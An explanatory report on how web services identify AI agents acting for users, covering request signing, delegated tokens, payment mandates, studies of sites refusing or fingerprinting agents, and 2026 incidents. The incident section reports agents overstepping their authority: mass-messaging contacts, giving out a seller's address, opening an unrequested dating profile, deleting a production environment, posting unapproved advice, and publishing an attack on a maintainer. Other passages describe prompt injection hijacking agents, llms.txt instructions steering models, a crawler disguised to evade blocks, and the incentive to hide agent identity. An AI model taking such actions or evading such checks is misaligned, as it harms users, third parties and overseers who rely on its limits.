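The signature in the example covers the shop's domain name but not the page or the action. Until it expires, anyone who copies the three lines, for instance from a server log, can reuse them in any request to the same shop, which engineers call *replay*. He could add them to requests from his own account, and the shop would mistake his bot for the operator's agent. The copied lines would not work at another shop because the domain name would not match.

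Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and a careful operator would limit them to minutes. The agent can also sign the page address and the type of action, which ties the signature to one step, such as confirming a checkout. To protect the contents of the order, the agent computes a short code from them and signs that too, so that no company handling the request on the way could change one cartridge to ten. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages and has no contents to protect, but it matters more for a shopping agent.

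If a thief steals the private key, the operator cannot cancel it immediately. The operator can remove the matching public key from its file, but each shop keeps accepting the old key until its saved copy of the file expires, which takes a day in the draft's sample file.

An agent inside the user's browser also needs a safe place for its private key. If Perplexity shipped the same key in every copy of Comet, somebody would soon extract it. Its servers could make each signature and send it to Ana's browser, but this would slow down every click. If each copy had its own key, every site that Ana's assistant visited could recognise her. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that stand for a company or a role, because a key tied to one person makes that person easy to track.

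### Who signs and who checks

Several large companies already use Web Bot Auth, although it is still a draft. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests, always with the address chatgpt.com. A shop can therefore tell that a request came from ChatGPT, but not which customer sent it. Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*.

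Most shops would have another company check the signatures. According to OpenAI, Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which host websites or shield them from unwanted traffic, do this for their customers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added the check to its web firewall in November 2025 (AWS 2025), about two weeks after Amazon sued Perplexity. After the check, each service decides whether to admit the agent.

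Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists the first products the company classed as "signed agents": ChatGPT agent, Goose (made by the payments company Block), Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare reserves another class, "verified bots", for programs whose owner, rather than a user, decides what they do. When a signed agent misbehaves at Ana's shop, Ana can't tell from the signature whether the software or the customer who directed it is at fault.

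### Tokens that name the user and the agent

The shop needs a record that leads back to Ana's approval to know that she agreed to something. OAuth, a widely used system for sharing access to accounts, can provide one. For example, it lets a calendar app read a traveller's bookings from an airline without knowing her airline password. The traveller approves the access, the airline's login server gives the app a *token*, and the app presents this token with its requests.

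Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out how a program can trade one token for another, and how the new token can name two parties. Suppose Ana's shop supports this. The assistant sends the shop's login server one token that stands for Ana and another that stands for itself. The server checks both and issues a new one, with contents such as these:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
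  "aud": "https://shop.example/orders",
  "sub": "ana_m",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/7f3a" },
  "scope": "orders:read orders:create",
  "exp": 1781290327
}
```

"iss" is the server that issued the token, and "aud" is the part of the shop that should accept it. "sub", the subject, is Ana, and "act", the actor, is her assistant. "scope" lists what the assistant may do, and "exp" is when the token expires. The server normally signs the token, so the shop can detect any change to it.

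This token is an example of delegation, but the standard also allows tokens that leave out the agent. If the assistant sends only Ana's token, the new token can name only Ana, which engineers call impersonation. Even if the assistant also sends its own token, the login server may omit the agent from the new one. A service that wants to identify agents has to set up its login server to name them.

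The agent's name is also only as informative as the registration behind it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, has let any program register itself with a server automatically. South criticises this in the OpenID Foundation's white paper because it creates large numbers of clients with no link to a developer or company. A token issued to such a client would name an agent that nobody could trace. South describes a proposed remedy in which the operator publishes a description of its software on its own website, much as it publishes a key under Web Bot Auth.

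Ana doesn't have to appear under her real name. Jones and colleagues allow a token to carry a pseudonym, which would suit places such as her support group. The server that issued the token would still know who she was.

### Limits on what the agent may do

The sample token lets the assistant view and place orders, so the shop would refuse a request to change Ana's address but not an order for ten cartridges. Each service defines its own permissions, and a shop is unlikely to create one that means "one cartridge for no more than €40".

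*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that can carry more detail. It uses three tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and the third is a *delegation token*, which Ana signs herself and which refers to the other two. The delegation token can state the agent's goal, its limits and when its authority ends. It can also give an address where a service can check whether Ana has withdrawn it.

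Few people would write such limits in code. South and colleagues suggest that Ana describe them in plain language, that a language model translate her description into formal rules, and that she check the rules before they take effect. They don't want services to rely on her description, because a model may misread it. Ordinary software can enforce a formal rule even when someone has tricked the agent.

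They also want the token to describe the agent's abilities. In one example, a doctor's agent can read only text. It logs into a telemedicine portal and recommends a diagnosis without having seen a specialist's video assessment. The agent adds a standard warning that it did not use all the information, but the doctor overlooks it. If the token had shown that the agent could not process video, the portal could have asked for a person to review the file.

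No token can show what the agent will do next. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that current methods authenticate the credential an agent carries but not the agent's instructions or intentions. If hidden text in a product photo hijacked the assistant a second after it received its token, the shop would still see a valid token. The token's limits would reduce the damage, though, which an ordinary session cookie can't do.

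### Withdrawing permission and passing work on

If Ana stops trusting her assistant, she can ask the shop's login server to cancel its access, but this may not work at once. Under the token exchange standard, the new token does not depend on the one the assistant traded in. Jones and colleagues leave it to each system whether cancelling the old token also cancels the new one, so the assistant might go on ordering until the new token runs out. In the example, the token lasts only ten minutes, which keeps that risk small. South suggests limiting the number of uses as well, since a fast agent can do a lot in ten minutes. A token good for one order would be enough for Ana's errand.

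It gets harder when one agent hands part of a job to another. Suppose Ana's assistant asks a courier company's agent to arrange the delivery with the shop. The new token could record both:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "https://courier.example/agent",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/7f3a" }
}
```

The outer name identifies the agent now making the request, and the inner name identifies the agent that passed on the work. Jones and colleagues tell services to base access decisions only on the user and the current agent, and to treat earlier names as "informational only". The shop could use this record after a mistake to see how the courier's agent became involved, but the record does not prove the assistant had the right to involve it.

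Ideally, each agent would pass on fewer permissions than it had, so the courier's agent could see the delivery address but not place orders. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along the way verify such a chain of delegation. Services also name their permissions differently, so one service's software can't reliably tell whether a permission from another is narrower or wider than its own. McGuinness's April 2026 draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, starts from the more basic problem that OAuth's various kinds of token have no consistent way to show that an agent is acting for someone.

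South describes two ways for agents to narrow permissions. They can go back to the login server each time they pass on work, which is slower but lets Ana cancel everything in one place. Or they can use tokens such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which the holder can restrict further without contacting anyone. Ana would have trouble cancelling these narrower tokens, because no server needs to have a record of them.

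### An agent in a browser has no token

Ana's assistant can't use any of this at most shops today, because it works through her browser session. To present a token, it would need the shop to run a login server that issues tokens and an interface that accepts them. Perplexity, for example, could not have built these for Amazon.

Even companies that control their own systems often don't give agents separate identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities and 45.6 percent run them on shared keys. They mention Block as one of the first companies to combine OAuth with separate identities for its software in everyday use.

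### Signed terms for one purchase

The orders token shows that Ana lets her assistant buy things, but not that she wanted this cartridge at this price. A *payment mandate* does show that, because it is a signed statement of the terms of one purchase. Google developed the best-documented version, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes it in detail.

Each purchase has two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the company that holds Ana's card details, and it can also go to the card network. If Ana is at her computer, the purchase runs as follows:

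1. The assistant fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed record of the contents and the price.
2. Ana sees the basket on a screen that no language model controls, and signs both mandates.
3. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the card company, which checks it and releases payment details for this purchase.
4. The assistant sends those details and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the mandate matches the basket it signed, takes the payment and returns a receipt.

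An ordinary checkout page does this well with much less machinery, and the specification accepts that such a page can often replace mandates when the customer approves the final basket herself. Mandates are more useful when Ana is away. She signs her limits in advance, allowing the assistant to buy one cartridge of a particular model for no more than €40. The signed limits contain the assistant's public key, so another program can't use them. When the assistant finds a suitable offer, it signs the final basket with its own key. The shop compares the basket with Ana's limits, so it would reject an order for ten cartridges. The shop sees only the limits that concern this purchase.

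In a dispute, the mandates and receipts would show what Ana had agreed to and what the shop had accepted. Under terms like Amazon's, which hold customers responsible for whatever happens under their accounts, such a record would mostly protect Ana. It would also protect the shop if a customer falsely claimed that her assistant had acted alone. AP2 leaves others to decide how a card company should use this evidence.

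The assistant drafts the terms that Ana signs. If it has misunderstood her, or if a web page has hijacked it, the screen may show ten cartridges, and Ana will have signed for ten if she approves without reading. The signature may also not be hers, because AP2 allows shops to accept mandates signed by agent companies on a trusted list. The shop then relies on the company's word that Ana agreed.

AP2 also forbids an agent from using the limits Ana set in advance for a second basket unless the first shop has rejected the order. This rule applies to the agent, and a hijacked agent might ignore it and use the same limits at two shops. The card company would probably notice first, since it receives the Payment Mandate for each purchase.

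Mandates also cover only purchases, so the shop would learn nothing from them if the assistant read Ana's order history, wrote a review or changed her address.

In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google says it gave the protocol (AP2) to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, to make it independent of any one platform. Kaushik, the association's chief technology officer, warns that without a common standard, companies will build incompatible payment systems for agents. Few shops use AP2 so far. Lumar, a company that tests websites, reported on its status page *AP2* in July 2026 that the protocol was in early pilots, with no upward trend.

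### What the service has to do

An operator can set a truthful User-Agent string, publish its IP addresses or sign its requests without asking any service. The service only has to check this information, and it loses nothing by ignoring it. Delegated tokens work only if the service issues them or accepts them from a login server it trusts. Mandates need the most cooperation, because the shop has to sign baskets and check mandates, and the card company and payment processor also have to take part.

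At a shop that has made no special arrangements for agents, Ana's assistant can prove at most its operator's web address, and only if the shop checks signatures. Without the shop's help, it can't prove her approval or her limits, the facts that would best protect her and the shop.

The methods are also at different stages. Token exchange is a finished standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical rules. So is the general method of signing web requests that Web Bot Auth builds on. Web Bot Auth is still a draft from an IETF working group. The current version is dated 1 September 2026 and expires in March 2027 unless its editors renew it. Its format has already changed, and Meunier and Major note that some agents still send an older form of the Signature-Agent line. The April draft on naming agents in tokens is one engineer's proposal, and the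 three-token scheme is a research proposal. AP2 is a published specification at version 0.2.

The table shows what a service can learn from each method if it makes the necessary checks.

| Method | Software is acting | Who runs it | Who authorised it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-Agent string | Claim that the service can't check | Claim that the service can't check | No | No |
| Published addresses | Yes, if the operator uses the addresses only for agents | Yes, if the addresses are the operator's own; no for an agent in the user's browser | No | No |
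| Web Bot Auth | Yes, if the agent signs | A web address, which may or may not reveal the company | No | At most the operator's own statement |
| Delegated token | Yes, if the login server names the agent | As much as the agent's registration reveals | Yes | Yes, usually in broad categories |
| Payment mandate | Yes, if the agent signs the basket | The agent's key, which need not reveal the company | Yes, though an agent company may sign for the user | Yes, for one purchase |

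## How services treat agents that declare themselves and agents that do not

An operator that can prove its agent's identity still has to decide whether to disclose it. People who think agents need not identify themselves predict that services will turn away those that do, as websites did with the Vivaldi browser. But services may recognise an agent even if it doesn't identify itself. Researchers tested both possibilities in 2026.

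### The same page under two names

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured what agents lose by giving their names. *Cloaking* means showing a program a different page from the one people see. The paper's main example is ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software puts in the User-Agent string when it fetches a page for a ChatGPT user. The name shows that software is acting and which company runs it, but not who asked for the page or why.

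Pages change between visits for ordinary reasons, such as a new headline or a different advertisement. To separate these changes from special treatment, Chen and colleagues did the following for each page:

1. They fetched it under Chrome's name.
2. They fetched it under 15 other identities in random order. These included the names of AI companies' programs and search engines, the Firefox browser, and a research bot that no website would know.
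3. At a random point in this sequence they fetched it as Chrome again, and they did so once more at the end.
4. They counted a page as altered only if it differed from the Chrome copies by clearly more than those copies differed from each other. They counted a refusal only if all three Chrome requests had succeeded.

The requests in each comparison came from the same program and network address, at most a minute or two apart, so in nearly every case only the name differed. Chen and colleagues started with the 10,000 most popular web domains in October 2026 and removed those that had no ordinary web page, refused Chrome or duplicated another site, which left 4,705 sites.

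| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, repeated as a check | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot, Google's search program | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% | 4.1% |

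When the program identified itself as ChatGPT-User, it got the same page as Chrome on 74 percent of sites, an altered page on 5 percent and a refusal on 21 percent. Almost 99 percent of the refusals under AI names recurred when the researchers tried again four or five days later, so they were not accidental.

Sites refused the name of Google's search program about as often as ChatGPT-User, and they refused an unknown name much less often. So they were refusing well-known names of automated programs, whether or not those programs were AI.

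Ana's office supply shop is probably not among the most popular sites, and smaller sites refused AI agents less often. In a sample of less popular sites, between 8 and 11 percent refused the three names used by AI agents that fetch pages on request. Online shops refused those names more often than the average site did, at about 29 percent of the popular shops and 13 percent of the smaller ones.

### Who sets the refusals

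Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic for 49 percent of the sites in the study but accounted for 75 percent of the refusals. Behind Akamai, 45 percent of sites refused ChatGPT-User and 32 percent refused the unknown bot, which suggests a general suspicion of automation. Behind Cloudflare, 27 percent refused ChatGPT-User but fewer than 1 percent refused the unknown bot, so the rules there must target particular bots by name. Chen and colleagues could not always tell whether a site's owner had chosen the rule.

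In 88 percent of the cases where a site refused one of the fetching programs, its robots.txt file did not forbid that program. And 62 percent of the sites whose file did forbid a fetching program served it the page anyway. So Ana can't tell from a shop's published rules whether it will admit her assistant, which supports Pattison and colleagues' demand that services publish what they block.

Bandara and colleagues say sites issue blanket refusals because the web has no way to tell a personal assistant from a program that copies pages in bulk. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) also lists mistaken identity as a cause, along with security concerns and deliberate blocks. But many sites make distinctions where they can. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one of the eight AI names Chen and colleagues tried, 726 refused all eight and 350 refused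 only programs that collect training data.

Chen and colleagues' most important result came from testing whether proof of identity helps. They asked Anthropic's real fetching program, which uses the name Claude-User and connects from addresses Anthropic publishes, to retrieve 180 pages whose sites had refused their own copy of the program. It retrieved 77 percent of them. The program itself did not fetch another 14 percent because of the site's robots.txt file or a similar objection. The sites blocked only 2 percent.

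The researchers were not OpenAI, so a website that turned away their "ChatGPT-User" was correctly turning away an impostor. The 21 percent therefore measures the effect of giving a name that the service can't check, and Chen and colleagues treat their refusal rates as an upper limit for a company's real program.

For an agent like Comet's Assistant, though, the high figure may be the relevant one. Its requests come from Ana's home IP address, so if it gave its name, it would look like the researchers' impostor. When the researchers repeated the test from a home connection, 16 percent of sites refused ChatGPT-User.

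A signature would in principle solve this problem because it works from any address, and Chen and colleagues recommend it. But they did not test signatures, and websites already know Anthropic. A shop could still refuse a small operator it has never heard of, even if the operator proved its web address.

### What a refusal does to the answer

Chen and colleagues tested whether refusals matter to users by giving six AI models the pages that the declared program had received. Each model summarised a page and answered a question about what the site offered. Another model then judged whether a user would learn something materially different than they would from the ordinary browser's copy.

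Two ordinary visits to the same page sometimes led to different answers, so the researchers subtracted that effect. On 38 pages that refused access, answers still changed 83 to 100 percentage points more often, depending on the model, because the models had only an error message to work from. The user may see the answer but not the error. If Ana asks which of five shops has the lowest price for her cartridge and two refuse her assistant, she may get the best price of three and think it is the best of five, unless the assistant tells her about the refusals.

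An assistant can detect a refusal, but it has no reason to suspect a problem when a page arrives with paragraphs missing. On pages with reduced text, the share of changed answers rose by 61 to 78 percentage points.

### Different pages, features and prices

Such alterations were rare. Sites altered pages for the unknown bot almost as often as for the AI names, usually by sending a simpler version, so much of the difference had little to do with AI. The AI names accounted for between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points of it.

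Chen and colleagues found four sites that sent AI programs text written for them that no browser received. On three of the sites the text was harmless, such as documentation for coding agents. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent a page containing a bank's sponsored text to every program that identified itself by an AI name, while ordinary browsers and Google's search crawler got the page without it. The researchers don't name the publisher, but the public report they cite about the same incident is about *Time* magazine.

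Open instructions to agents are more common. About 17 percent of the domains publish a file called llms.txt, written for AI models. On around 70 sites, the file contains instructions on how to describe the company, which pages to trust over other people's, or which of its products to recommend. Models' answers were consistent with such an instruction 57 percent of the time when they read it, and 50 percent when the researchers removed it. Warning the models not to trust text from the page barely changed the difference. An office supply shop could use the file to steer Ana's assistant towards its own brand, although anyone who opened the file would see this.

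There is little evidence on whether shops charge agents different prices. Chen and colleagues report no shop that did, but their method compares text and could easily miss a changed number. *Private Again* (2026), a legal paper, argues that agents could make price discrimination harder because the seller doesn't learn who the customer is or where she lives. That can't help Ana while her assistant uses her account, since the shop already has her address and order history. The shop would also learn from a label that she uses an agent, and it might guess that she is comparing prices or that she no longer compares them herself.

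### Refusals inside accounts

The main limit of this evidence is that Chen and colleagues measured only programs that read public pages. They never logged in, and they left out login, cart and search pages, whereas Ana's assistant arrives with a valid cookie. A shop may be more lenient with a known customer's session, or stricter because the session can be used to spend money.

The evidence on agents inside accounts consists of news reports. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an article from The Verge about companies refusing agents in autumn 2026. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Delta Air Lines stopped agents from booking tickets, and Yelp said it admits only agents that pay for its data. Users reported that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents, though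 it is unclear whether those companies meant to block them.

A verified name would probably not have helped at the two banks, because they objected to agents in general. Many of the public websites in Chen and colleagues' study instead objected to a name that nobody could check.

Elsewhere, operators have gained access through agreements. According to the same article, Meta arranged for Muse to shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and Shopify opened its network of shops to AI agents a year after telling them that its checkouts were for humans. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) also reports that some retailers accept shopping agents while others, including Amazon, block them. News publishers are moving towards lists of approved visitors too. Southern's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (2026) reports that Reuters and *Time* now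 admit only bots they have approved, and Deck's *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (2026) describes a similar default at the *Journal*.

A service can put an operator on such a list only if it knows who the operator is, so this kind of access requires declaring. But someone who runs a free assistant on her laptop can't negotiate with Walmart the way a company of Meta's size can.

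### What operators disclose now

Most operators have not committed to disclosure. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public documents about 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025. For 21 of them, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven of the 30 had a published, stable User-Agent string and a list of network addresses, so a service could check who runs the agent. Six used a string like Chrome's and connected from users' own or other residential addresses. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests at that time.

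Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behave, so some may disclose more than their documentation describes. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Companies that sell agent-building tools to businesses generally leave disclosure to the business that uses them. An employee who receives a message from such an agent would depend on that business to tell her that an agent sent it.

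### Recognising an undeclared agent

Two groups of researchers built websites to test whether a service can recognise agents that do not identify themselves. They recorded technical details of each visitor's browser and how the visitor typed, scrolled and used the mouse.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, ran seven agents, including Comet's, a thousand times each on three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and taking part in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers trained a program on 80 percent of the recordings to label each one as the work of a human or a particular agent, then tested it on the rest. A score of 1 would mean that it labelled every recording correctly.

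The program scored about 0.82 using browser details alone, because several agents use the same ordinary browser on the same kind of computer. It scored above 0.999 using behaviour alone, and made no mistakes using both. It came close to its best result after about a minute of activity, so a shop might recognise an agent before it reached the checkout.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested six agents, 30 people and three conventional programs that collect web pages. Their own program identified visitors by the timing of their requests and the way their software set up its connection. It identified every visitor correctly once it had a full session to examine, but after only three requests its score was a little above 0.6, which is too low to justify blocking anyone.

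Connection details alone often failed to distinguish the agents of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI from one another. A shop may therefore detect that software is acting without learning who runs it, and detection does not show whether Ana authorised the order or what limits she set.

Perfect scores in these experiments don't mean that a shop could achieve them:

- The programs only had to choose among visitors of kinds they had already seen. When Wang and colleagues trained theirs on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 from behaviour alone, and to between 0.93 and 0.97 with browser details added.
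- The people were few and not very varied. Wang and colleagues recruited students, and Kang and colleagues recorded their volunteers on a researcher's laptop.
- Neither group tested an agent whose operator was working to avoid detection. Both expect accuracy to fall as agents change.

For customers, the most important limit of Wang and colleagues' test is that it included only about 110 recordings of humans. The program classified all of them correctly, but with so few, its true error rate on humans could still be nearly 3 percent. Suppose agents make 100 of a shop's 10,000 daily visits. A detector that caught every agent but wrongly flagged 3 percent of human visits would flag 297 of them, so about three out of four flagged visits would be human. If the detector had learned only from students, a blind customer who uses a screen reader instead of a mouse might be flagged every time.

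The tools that ordinary websites use are also much weaker than the researchers' programs. When Wang and colleagues turned on the controls for blocking AI bots in Cloudflare's free service and sent the seven agents through their tasks again, six finished. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which it lists as a verified bot, so the block probably worked because Manus had identified itself.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found that some defences detect agents much better than others. A few agents got past every defence tested, while products advertised as hard to detect did not necessarily do better and were sometimes easier to spot. Large services do notice some agents. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a paper on testing agents, mentions that Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary site sometimes show captchas or deny access when they suspect automation. Amazon also recognised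 Muse, which Amazon says didn't identify itself.

### What an operator gains by declaring

The two sets of findings can be put together in a simple calculation. Suppose a successful visit is worth V to the operator. A share r of services refuse agents that declare themselves, so a declared agent earns on average (1 − r)V per visit. Services catch and turn away a silent agent on a share d of visits, and each time this costs the operator a further C in blocks, lawsuits or lost reputation. The silent agent earns (1 − d)V − dC. Silence pays better when

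d < r × V / (V + C)

If an agent that gets caught loses only that visit, its operator gains from silence whenever services catch silent agents less often than they refuse declared ones. The refusal rate was about 18 percent for the researchers' unverified Claude-User. Anthropic's real program got 77 percent of the refused pages, which would lower the rate to roughly 4 percent. An operator whose name services can't verify would therefore gain from silence at any detection rate below 18 percent, while one they can verify would gain only below 4 percent. If getting caught also brings a penalty equal to the value of a visit, these thresholds fall by half. The figures come from public pages, so they only illustrate how verification changes the incentive.

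Chen and colleagues found that 61 percent of the refusals a program received when it gave an AI name disappeared when it gave Chrome's name instead, which gives agents a reason to hide what they are.

At least one operator seems to have disguised its programs to get past sites' blocks. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes a test that Cloudflare ran in 2025 on new websites whose rules forbade all bots. When the sites blocked Perplexity's declared programs, they received requests for the same pages that were labeled as coming from Chrome and came from addresses Perplexity did not publish. Cloudflare estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million under the declared name. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped when a site refused it. Cloudflare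 sells protection against such traffic, and the test covered reading pages, not using accounts. Staufer and colleagues report Perplexity's position that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant.

Cloudflare responded by removing Perplexity from its list of verified bots and blocking the disguised traffic for its customers. These measures harm the operator. With a shopping agent, much of the harm may fall on the user instead, because the shop can close Ana's account while the operator keeps its other customers. An operator that ignores her loss will leave its agent unidentified more often than she would want.

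Verification gives agents little reason to declare themselves where a service refuses every agent. The refusal rate r is 1 there, so a declared agent gains nothing, and an undeclared one does better unless the service nearly always catches it or the penalty is high. At a bank like JPMorgan Chase or a marketplace like eBay, agents would benefit from declaring themselves only if the service changed its policy or the law limited refusals.

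Services may have a commercial reason to stop refusing agents. Ginzburg (2026), in *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend*, argues that agents refused by one service send their customers to another. Ginzburg runs an AI company and so has an interest in this conclusion. Amazon evidently thinks it can afford to lose those sales, but a small shop like Ana's has more reason to worry.

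Operators and infrastructure companies are also trying to reduce the disadvantages of declaring an agent. According to 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026), Meta and others are working on a common standard for authorised agents. When an agent's customers all share one name, a single abusive customer can get everyone blocked. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a remedy called a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one customer of the operator. A shop could use it to block the abusive customer and still admit Ana. But if her code were the same at every shop, it would make her easy to track, as a personal signing key would.

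## Cases where an agent was taken for the person

When an operator doesn't label its agent, the people who deal with the agent have only the user's name to identify it by. Several incidents from 2026 show what can happen as a result, but few are clear cases of mistaken identity, and a label would have prevented less of the harm than supporters of disclosure might expect.

### Messages from a person's own account

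In January 2026 Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, to send him a news digest at 5:30 each morning. He then gave it access to Apple's iMessage. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts.

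A message from Boyd's iMessage account looks like a message from Boyd. His contacts probably realized quickly that an agent was sending the messages, since hardly anyone sends that many. A closing line such as "sent by Boyd's assistant" would have made the messages less confusing, but his contacts would still have received them. A limit on how many messages the agent could send would have prevented most of the trouble.

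In September 2026, a few days after Meta launched its AI agent Muse, Matt Robb used it to handle an item he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes screenshots that Robb posted. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb didn't realise that anyone was coming. When Sood wrote, Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or Robb had already authorised it to do this.

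It is also unclear whether the buyer knew that Muse was writing. If not, a notice might have led a careful buyer to ask Robb himself to confirm before setting out. But Robb most needed to be told something, and a notice to the buyer would not have reached him. Meta runs both Muse and Marketplace, so Marketplace was better placed than almost any other service to know that an agent was acting. The simplest remedy is for an agent to check with its user before giving a stranger the user's address, which requires no disclosure to anyone else.

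### A dating profile nobody asked for

AFP's *Hot bots* (2026) describes a user named Luo who wanted to explore what his OpenClaw agent could do. He told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. He later found that it was screening potential dates for him on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for partners for their users, through a new account he had never asked for.

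Because the site was built for agents, visitors had little reason to think that Luo himself was writing. They could still wrongly assume that he was looking for a partner, as a dating profile implies. Luo had no matches when AFP spoke to him, so the harm was slight.

Visitors needed to know whether Luo had authorised this profile. Telling them again that software was acting would not have helped, and even an accurate record of his instruction might have misled them, because "other platforms" can be read to include a dating site. If the agent had asked Luo before signing up, his answer would have settled the matter.

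AFP also found that at least one of the site's most popular profiles used a real person's photos without permission. This is spoofing, which differs from Luo's case because the person in the photos had given nobody any authority. The photos would have been just as misleading if the profile had truthfully said that an agent ran it.

### An engineer's permissions at Amazon

Computer systems can also treat an agent as the person it works for. In mid-December 2025, part of AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, stopped working in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. They said Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was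 working on, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The change went ahead without the second person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, one with broader permissions than the company intended, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The Financial Times also reported a second outage. Amazon first said this event had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false".

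The engineers knew that Kiro was working, so a label on its actions would probably not have shortened the inquiry. A label could have prevented the outage only if the permission system had acted on it, for example by letting the engineer delete an environment but refusing the same request from an agent. Amazon and its critics agree that the permissions were too broad, so knowing what the agent was allowed to do would have been more useful than a label. Amazon responded by requiring a colleague's review before anyone changes the systems that customers use, which also catches human mistakes.

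If the Financial Times is right that AWS gave Kiro its user's full permissions, that is somewhat inconsistent with Amazon's demand that Perplexity label its agent.

### A labelled answer at Meta

A label did not prevent an incident at Meta in March 2026. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to internal communications and an incident report described by The Information. An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

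Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, does not say whose name the post carried. He quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a disclaimer in the footer identified the bot, and that the employee's own reply in the thread showed awareness of it. Meta said that no user data was mishandled, and that the employee should have known better or done other checks. The company has an interest in blaming a person rather than its tool, but other staff could check its account of the reply by looking at the thread.

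If Meta is right, nobody mistook the agent for the engineer, and the disclosure did not prevent the harm. Readers of such a footer learn that software wrote the answer, but not whether the engineer has checked it. On a company forum, they may well assume that a colleague who uses a tool has read its output. A note that nobody had reviewed the answer would have been a more useful warning than the word "bot".

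### An agent with its own name and no known owner

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. It worked from its own account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. The project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and its maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then attacked him in a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog.

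In this case, people could tell that an agent was running the account. The programmer Willison (2026) thought the proposed change was clearly AI-generated, and noticed a string of the crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw in the account's profile. Shambaugh had also recognised the agent, which helped him because he could tell that the attack did not come from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him.

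Shambaugh could not find out who was responsible, and in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* he complains of "zero traceability" to whoever was behind the agent. He worked out from the account's public activity that the agent had run for 59 hours without a break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. It went on submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

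The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the agent a social experiment. According to Shambaugh, the operator had run it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep personal data from leaking. The operator had also switched between AI models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. When the agent reported the bad reaction, the operator replied only that it "should act more professional".

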